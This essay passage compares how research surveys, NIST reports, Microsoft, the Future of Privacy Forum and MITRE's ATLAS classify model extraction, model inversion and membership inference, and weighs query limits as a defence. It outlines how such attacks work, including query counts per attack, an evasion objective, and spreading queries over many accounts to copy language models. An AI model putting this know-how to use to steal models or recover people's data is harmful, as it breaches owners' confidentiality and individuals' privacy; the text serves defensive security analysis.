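They give model inversion a second name, hill-climbing, and cite work on biometric systems from as early as 2005. In a hill-climbing attack, the attacker repeatedly changes an artificial face or fingerprint and keeps the changes that raise the system's matching score. Fredrikson and colleagues' face reconstructions of 2015 worked much like this, so the approach was older than the name "model inversion". The name "hill-climbing" does not suit the warfarin attack, in which the attacker tries every possible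 genotype and picks the most likely one.

The table in Biggio and Roli's survey does not include membership inference, and the survey does not cite Shokri and colleagues, whose preprint had been available for 21 months when the journal accepted the survey in July 2018. The omission probably has more to do with the survey's focus on evasion and poisoning than with its scheme, since a membership test is clearly a querying strategy that reveals confidential information about people.

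### One attack under five schemes

Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the 2015 face recogniser is a good test of these schemes because it has two steps. If a company trains a model to recognise its clients' employees and offers it through an API that returns confidence values, an attacker could copy the model with queries and then reconstruct an employee's face from the copy.

| Scheme | Copying the model | Reconstructing a face from the copy |
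|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | No violation, unless the attacker later uses the copy for evasion (integrity) | No violation |
| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | Exploratory; no violation, unless the copy exposes users | Exploratory; privacy |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | Black-box; confidentiality in the text, privacy in the table | Confidentiality and privacy in the text; training data extraction, under privacy, in the table |
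| Papernot and colleagues, 2018 | Black-box; confidentiality in the text, privacy in the table | Privacy, if the attacker is another user; training data extraction, under privacy, in the table |
| Biggio and Roli, 2018 | Test data; privacy / confidentiality | Test data; privacy / confidentiality |

In 2010 the taxonomy had no entry for stealing the company's model or recovering its clients' faces. By 2018 taxonomies had room for both steps, but Biggio and Roli put them in the same cell.

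The row for 2011 depends on who is in the photographs, because the definition covers only "users" of the system. Employees who log in with their faces are users. If the company had trained the model on pictures of strangers from the internet, the definition would not cover those strangers.

None of the schemes has a natural place for an attacker whose access changes between the two steps. He can only query the company's model, but he has every parameter of the copy. Papernot and colleagues' table has one row for each kind of access, and this attacker moves from one row to the other without breaking into anything.

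There is a case for Biggio and Roli's single cell, because both steps begin with the same queries, and a provider can make both harder by limiting queries or returning only labels. The single cell may be enough for a designer who wants a short checklist.

But the two properties protect different people. If the company publishes its model, it gives up the model's confidentiality, and anyone who then reads the parameters does nothing wrong. Publication also makes it easier to reconstruct the employees' faces, however, and the company cannot consent to that on their behalf. The defences differ too. Differential privacy can hide one person's record, but an attacker can still copy a differentially private model, as Tramèr and colleagues pointed out. Someone who treated "privacy / confidentiality" as one requirement and met it with differential privacy would leave the model unprotected. These are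 good reasons to keep the categories separate, as *SoK* does in its 2018 text but not in its table.

### Secrecy or property

Copying a model is less obviously a breach of confidentiality. Papernot and colleagues reason that if a model is intellectual property, as in financial market systems, its owner must keep the model and its parameters confidential. Secrecy then serves to protect property, and the owner may be mainly concerned about losing sales.

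Extracting an exact copy of a model fits well under confidentiality. The attacker learns parameters that the owner meant to withhold, the owner still has the model, and nobody can undo the disclosure. Treating the copying as a leak also suggests useful defenses, such as returning less precise answers, and it covers models that nobody sells, such as a bank's own fraud detector.

In *SoK*, confidentiality covers the model's "structure or parameters". An imitation made by distillation need not contain any of the original's parameters, so it would not violate confidentiality in this sense. The owner would still say that someone had stolen his work, even though the customer who made the imitation was entitled to every answer he received, since a prediction API exists to reveal how the model responds to inputs.

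Misuse of a model can also harm its owner's property interests when the model is no longer secret. If a developer publishes a model's parameters under a licence that forbids commercial use and a competitor sells the model anyway, the developer loses income even though the competitor has disclosed nothing.

A separate category for property would cover both the imitation and the breach of licence. But it would also require deciding whether a model's answers belong to the provider who computed them or the customer who paid for them, which can't be done by classifying attacks. Keeping extraction under confidentiality avoids the question of ownership, but then the category should include a model's behaviour as well as its parameters. Even this stretches the meaning of confidentiality, because the provider sells that behaviour to anyone with an account.

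### Several goals in one attack

An attacker who copies the face recogniser may want free predictions, the employees' faces, or a disguise that fools the system. A taxonomy can classify the copying by what the attacker wants it for, as the Berkeley group did when it put Lowd and Meek's reverse engineering under integrity. The owner then knows which harm to expect, but he cannot see the attacker's purpose while the queries are arriving, and the attacker may not have decided on one yet.

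Biggio and Roli's framework can classify the same queries in two ways, depending on how the attacker uses the results. In their gray-box case, an attacker collects similar data, uses the target to label it and trains a surrogate classifier, which helps him prepare an evasion attack. The framework counts this surrogate as part of his knowledge. If he sells the surrogate instead, he has committed model extraction, which the framework counts as a goal.

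Papernot and colleagues let a paper appear in several cells, but they mostly repeat papers to show differences in access. The paper by Tramèr and colleagues appears twice under model extraction and nowhere else. Tramèr and colleagues also name evasion as a motive and reconstruct 40 faces from a copied model, so their paper could arguably have been listed under integrity and training data extraction too.

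It seems better to classify each step of an attack by its immediate result, and to record which steps make others easier. Copying a model would count as extraction and reconstructing data from the copy as inversion, with a link between them. Without the link, a company that does not mind losing its model might ignore extraction and overlook the risk to the people in its training data. Listing every attack under every goal it might serve would be complete but not very informative, because nearly any attack is easier with a copy of the model and extraction would appear almost everywhere.

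### What remains of "exploratory"

The word "exploratory" had changed meaning several times by 2018, and the later taxonomies did not use it consistently either. In the introduction to the 2016 *SoK*, exploratory attacks induce chosen outputs, while "oracle attacks" extract the model. In the section on threats, Papernot and colleagues call all attacks at prediction time exploratory, including those that only gather information. By that definition, all 17 papers in their table cover exploratory attacks, so the term does not distinguish between them.

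Biggio and Roli define an exploratory attacker as one who can manipulate only test data, and equate this with evasion. But their own table contradicts this, because it also puts extraction and inversion in the test-data row.

The broad meaning is still useful because it separates attackers who only query a model from those who tamper with its training, and an owner needs different defences against each. The owner can check where training data comes from to prevent poisoning, but this will not stop anyone from copying the finished model. However, "test data" and "prediction time" express the same distinction more clearly, and readers are less likely to mistake them for a description of the attacker's purpose.

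There is also a technical argument for a broad category, since attacks with very different purposes can use almost the same calculation. Biggio and Roli write evasion as an optimisation problem. If the attacker wants the model to assign an altered image x′ to class k, he maximises

f_k(x′) − max f_l(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

where f_k(x′) is the model's confidence in class k, the maximum runs over all other classes l, and d_max limits how far x′ may differ from the original image x. Suppose that he drops the limit and starts from a black image. He is then doing almost what Fredrikson and colleagues did in 2015, when they maximised the confidence f_name(x) to reconstruct a face.

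## Standards bodies and companies adopt the categories, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 several organisations began to write the kind of standards and checklists for machine learning that security teams often work from. All of them included model extraction, model inversion and membership inference, but they differed over which heading to put these attacks under, and over whether query access was a kind of attack, an ability of the attacker or a step towards an attack.

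### Oracle attacks

In October 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft report 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) had reviewed more than a dozen surveys, including Biggio and Roli's and the 2018 version of *SoK*, and picked out the terms that seemed most common. Four of the five researchers worked for MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government.

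Tabassi and colleagues sorted the material into attacks, defences and consequences, to match the threats, vulnerabilities and impacts of an ordinary risk assessment. Earlier taxonomies had treated the consequence as part of the attacker's intent, but this one separated the two because the outcome also depends on the defences and may differ from what the attacker wanted. The separation suits model extraction well, because a spammer who copies a filter to evade it has exposed the filter even if he never gets a message through.

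Attacks on a finished model are either evasion attacks or oracle attacks. In an oracle attack, the attacker sends inputs through an API, observes the outputs, and infers something about the model or its training data. Extraction, inversion and membership inference are all oracle attacks. They share mainly this means of access, since one attacker may want a company's model parameters and another a patient's genotype.

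The draft is inconsistent about where oracle attacks belong. Its outline lists them under evasion, beside attacks that use gradients and attacks that do not. This was probably a slip, because the text and a diagram treat oracle attacks and evasion as separate classes, and testing for membership does not involve evasion. The draft also uses "oracle" for part of the attacker's knowledge, as one of two sources of information available to a black-box attacker, the other being samples of the training data.

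The draft lists model inversion only under oracle attacks, which it defines by their use of an API, so it also leaves out some inversion attacks. Fredrikson and colleagues, for example, did not need BigML's API when they guessed survey answers from the counts stored in a downloaded decision tree.

All three attacks result in a confidentiality violation, in which an attacker "extracts or infers usable information about the model and data". Tabassi and colleagues include building a substitute model, so a substitute counts even if it contains none of the original's parameters. *SoK* had mentioned only a model's structure or parameters. A privacy violation is a confidentiality violation in which the attacker obtains personal information.

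In the draft's main text, the victims of a privacy violation can be people "either included in the training data or not", which would cover a warfarin patient who never joined the study. The glossary would exclude him, because it restricts privacy violations to people in the training data.

The account of membership inference contains a plainer mistake. It describes the attacker as determining whether records "belong to the same distribution as the training dataset". These attacks are usually tested on members and non-members from the same population, so the correct answer would be "yes" for every record.

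### The objection from Carnegie Mellon

NIST accepted comments on NIST IR 8269 until 30 January 2020 (NIST 2019). Galyardt, Spring and VanHoudnos, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, responded that month. In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, they call it "questionable" to reduce privacy to a type of confidentiality violation. Privacy is a human right under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and countries interpret it differently. The three researchers suggest that NIST might want another term.

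Their objection is sound for privacy in general. A hospital could keep its records secret and still violate patients' privacy by using the records for a purpose they never agreed to. The objection is weaker against classifying the three attacks under confidentiality, because the definition SEI recommends, from US law, includes "means for protecting personal privacy and proprietary information". That covers both the people's data and the owner's model. The patient outside the study is again the difficult case. Nobody has disclosed a record of his that the model's owner held, but he may still feel that his privacy was invaded.

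The wider complaint was that NIST had left out security policies, the rules that state what a particular system must protect. For example, a model might count the people in a video frame and be able to save a small picture of each. The pictures help auditors at a secure door, but in a pharmacy queue they breach the policy because they identify customers. Whether the model is secure therefore depends on the policy that applies where it is used.

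The argument applies to extraction too. A taxonomy can classify extraction as a threat to confidentiality, but whether a particular model is confidential depends on its owner. If the owner lets anyone download a model from BigML's gallery, a customer who reconstructs it from queries breaks no rule about secrecy. If the owner keeps the model hidden and sells its predictions, the same queries may violate the owner's policy.

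Galyardt and her colleagues also wanted NIST to use its existing definition of an adversary, which covers anyone who lacks authority to access or change information, or who "works to defeat any protections" of it. Under this definition, a paying customer who has authority to send queries becomes an adversary only by working against a protection, for instance by using false accounts to get around a quota. SEI describes adversaries with authorised access as insiders. Read literally, that would include any stranger who opens an account with a prediction service and copies the model, although most security teams would look for insiders among their own staff.

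Another criticism was that the draft's account of attacks on finished models implicitly assumed supervised learning, in which every training example has a label. This applies more to evasion than to oracle attacks. Two years earlier, LOGAN had tested membership in the training data of image generators, which assign no labels.

### Sorting by the triad and by harm

Microsoft published its own list of failure modes in November 2019, written with researchers at Harvard. It labels each deliberate attack by whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it puts model inversion, membership inference and model extraction under confidentiality. The list has no separate entry for query access, but it notes whether each attack breaks the traditional rules of access and authorisation. These three do not, so a company that searched its logs for break-ins would find nothing, because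 the attacker used only an interface that the company had opened to him.

*Warning Signs*, which the Future of Privacy Forum had published two months earlier, sorts attacks by harm instead. Hall and Burt distinguish informational harms, in which information leaks, from behavioural harms, in which someone manipulates what a model does. They class membership inference, inversion and extraction as informational, and poisoning and evasion as behavioural. The white paper was meant for lawyers and privacy officers as well as engineers, and readers don't need to know the triad to understand its two categories.

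Sorting by harm can cover people whom the other schemes struggle to include. Hall and Burt describe a model that detects anxiety and depression in children from their voices. With such a model, any recording of a child's voice may reveal a diagnosis, even if the child had no connection with the training data. They count this as an informational harm and argue that protecting only the people in the training data is a mistake. McSherry and other critics of model inversion had good reason not to call such an inference a leak. A scheme based on harm can include it without settling that argument, because the scheme doesn't require a break-in or a disclosed record.

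The approach loses some precision. Hall and Burt write that model inversion recreates "the actual data the model was originally trained upon", but neither the warfarin attack nor the face attack recreated that data. They also argue that extraction is a privacy risk because models retain representations of their training data. This argument, which had already appeared in *SoK*, holds for only some types of model.

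Membership inference can also be useful to people whose data a company holds. Hall and Burt mention a technique from Cornell researchers that helps people find out whether a text model was trained on their data, so they can enforce European privacy law. The calculation may be the same as an attacker's, but Hall and Burt note that not every use of these techniques is an attack in the ordinary sense.

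### Queries as a step

MITRE used the classes from 8269 again in *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), a report that opens with the US intelligence agencies' interest in machine learning. *Odyssey* defines an oracle attack as querying a system "with the goal of compromising the confidentiality" of the system or its data. The definition now explicitly includes the attacker's goal as well as the channel. The report also uses "inversion attack" as another name for the whole class, which is confusing because it makes extraction a kind of inversion.

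Winder and colleagues match each consequence to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software flaws and their effects. For confidentiality, the entry is "read data", meaning the unauthorised disclosure of content. The term is familiar to security staff, but it describes a stolen file better than an extracted model, because the service discloses each answer by design and the attacker obtains the secret only by combining the answers.

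ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, deals with combinations more directly. It grew out of a threat matrix that MITRE, Microsoft and other companies released in October 2020, and is modelled on MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. Each column represents an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as gaining access or taking information out.

The 2025 versions of ATLAS list access to a model's prediction API and full access to the model as separate techniques for gaining access. Taking information out through the API comes later, under exfiltration, as a single technique whose three variants are membership inference, inversion and extraction. ATLAS thus separates gaining access from taking information out, which 8269 had combined. A fraudster who opens an account with a prediction service has completed the first step, whether or not he goes on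 to copy the model or test whether a person's record was in the training data.

The attack on the 2015 face recogniser fits this arrangement much better than it fitted the academic tables. The attacker gains API access, extracts the model, and then has full access to a copy that he can invert. ATLAS still leaves some ambiguity, because it classifies the copying of a model by the attacker's purpose, and the owner would see similar queries whatever the purpose. Copying a model to prepare an evasion attack has its own entry, as a way of building a proxy model, while copying it to steal it belongs under exfiltration.

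### NIST moves the attacks under privacy

NIST withdrew 8269 on 8 March 2023 and replaced it with a draft of a new report, AI 100-2. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, in March 2025. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator, an international catalogue of AI policies, still listed that edition in May 2026. The report is voluntary guidance with no legal force.

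Vassilev and colleagues drop the oracle class. In the part on predictive AI, which covers models that classify inputs or predict numbers, they list query access as one of six capabilities an attacker may have. An attacker with query access can send queries and receive predictions, either "labels or model confidences", for example from a cloud service. Vassilev and colleagues link query access to black-box evasion, to attacks that waste a model's computing time or energy, and to every privacy attack that needs no knowledge of the training data, architecture or parameters. The other five capabilities concern control over the training data, its labels, the test data, the model or the source code.

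Knowledge is a separate dimension from capability. A bank that has uploaded its loan records to Amazon has query access and knows the training data but not the parameters, so it can be a gray-box attacker against its own model. Under *SoK*'s definitions, it was a white-box attacker. Someone who inverts a downloaded decision tree knows a great deal but may need none of the six capabilities, because reading parameters counts as knowledge and "model control" means changing them. Separating the two solves 8269's problem with inversion attacks that send no queries.

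The capability is still coarse, because it covers any number of queries and any kind of answer. Someone comparing two interfaces would have to record those details separately.

The three attacks now fall under "privacy compromise", the leakage of "restricted or proprietary information". Vassilev and colleagues divide this category into attacks on data, such as membership inference, and attacks on the model, such as model extraction. They acknowledge that the traditional cybersecurity term would be confidentiality, and explain that researchers in the field have tended to use "privacy" for both kinds of attack.

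This reverses the arrangement of 2019, when privacy was a part of confidentiality. It also strengthens the SEI's objection, because a competitor who copies a fraud detector may learn nothing about any person, yet the copying counts as a privacy compromise. The subdivision reduces the problem, since a reader who reaches the two types of target can still tell whose secret is at stake, but a security officer who looks for model theft under "confidentiality" may not get that far.

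The report's index of attacks has no entry for model inversion. The nearest terms are reconstruction, which means inferring the content or features of training data, and attribute inference, which appears in the text but not in the index and means inferring sensitive attributes of training records. These names separate the face attack from the warfarin attack more clearly than "model inversion" did. But both definitions refer to training data, so they exclude the patient who never joined the study, although the main text of the 2019 draft had included him.

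In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the page that contains the index of predictive attacks. The placement of model extraction doesn't depend on that page, because the text and the main diagram also list it under privacy.

The separate index for generative AI, such as language models and image generators, lists membership inference, data extraction and prompt extraction as privacy compromises, but it has no entry for model extraction. Eleven months later, US developers were accusing competitors of copying their language models through millions of queries, a kind of attack that a company using only the generative index as its checklist would have missed.

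Here is how the schemes compare:

| Scheme | Model extraction | Model inversion | Membership inference | Query access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabassi and colleagues, NIST draft, 2019 | Oracle attack; confidentiality | Oracle attack; confidentiality, and privacy if the information is personal | Oracle attack; confidentiality, and privacy if the information is personal | An attack class, and also a kind of knowledge |
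| Microsoft, 2019 | Confidentiality | Confidentiality | Confidentiality | No separate entry |
| Hall and Burt, 2019 | Informational harm | Informational harm | Informational harm | A condition of many attacks, discussed under defences |
| Winder and colleagues, 2021 | Oracle attack; confidentiality | Oracle attack; confidentiality | Oracle attack; confidentiality | An attack class |
| ATLAS, 2025 | Exfiltration through the API | Exfiltration through the API | Exfiltration through the API | A step |
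| Vassilev and colleagues, NIST, 2025 | Privacy, attack on the model | Privacy, attack on data (as reconstruction or attribute inference) | Privacy, attack on data | A capability |

### What a limit on queries would stop

Hall and Burt conclude that restricting queries would hinder all three attacks, since each is described as needing query access. They call limits on access to a model's output, together with ways of detecting abuse, "among the most simple and effective ways" to protect against the attacks they describe. ATLAS also lists limiting the number of queries as a countermeasure to all three.

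The 2019 draft names oracle attacks as a class but doesn't provide defences against all of them. Tabassi and colleagues define these attacks by their use of an API, but they don't list query limits among the defences. For attacks on finished models, they recommend ways to make misclassification harder, differential privacy and encrypting customers' inputs, none of which prevents someone from copying the model. The glossary defines a defence that adds randomness to a model's outputs to give attackers imperfect feedback, but the chapter on defences mentions it only as a way to achieve differential privacy. In *Odyssey*, the chapter on mitigations has sections for poisoning, evasion and tampering but none for oracle attacks.

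Even as a shared control, a limit would affect the attacks very unequally. Suppose that a service allows each customer 1,000 queries in total. The experiments of Tramèr, Fredrikson, Shokri, Papernot and their colleagues give an idea of what an attacker could still do:

| Attack | Queries to the target | With a limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a two-class logistic regression | 41 on average | Succeeds |
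| Copy BigML's credit tree | 1,150 | Falls just short of a full copy |
| Infer a sensitive answer from the steak survey | 4 per person | Covers 250 people |
| Test for membership, with shadow models trained on the attacker's own data | 1 per record | Covers 1,000 people |
| Reconstruct a face from the softmax model | About 115,000 | Fails |
| Train a substitute to fool Amazon's digit model | 800 | Succeeds |

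The query limit would stop the face reconstruction and make the larger models harder to copy. It would barely affect membership inference, because an attacker who cares about one person needs only one query. Rounding the confidence values, which defeated the face attack, would not help much either, so the owner has to change how the model is trained. Grouping all three attacks under one heading, whether "oracle" or "exfiltration", makes the shared control easy to see but hides this difference.

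The effectiveness of a query limit also depends on how well the provider can tell its customers apart. With a limit of 1,000 queries each, the roughly 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February 2026 accusation could have sent 24 million queries, more than Anthropic said they sent.

A query limit doesn't apply to a copied model, so it protects the people in the training data from later attacks on the copy only if it prevents extraction. A defender can trace that sequence in ATLAS, from API access to full access. NIST's main diagram shows extraction beside the attacks on data but doesn't connect them.
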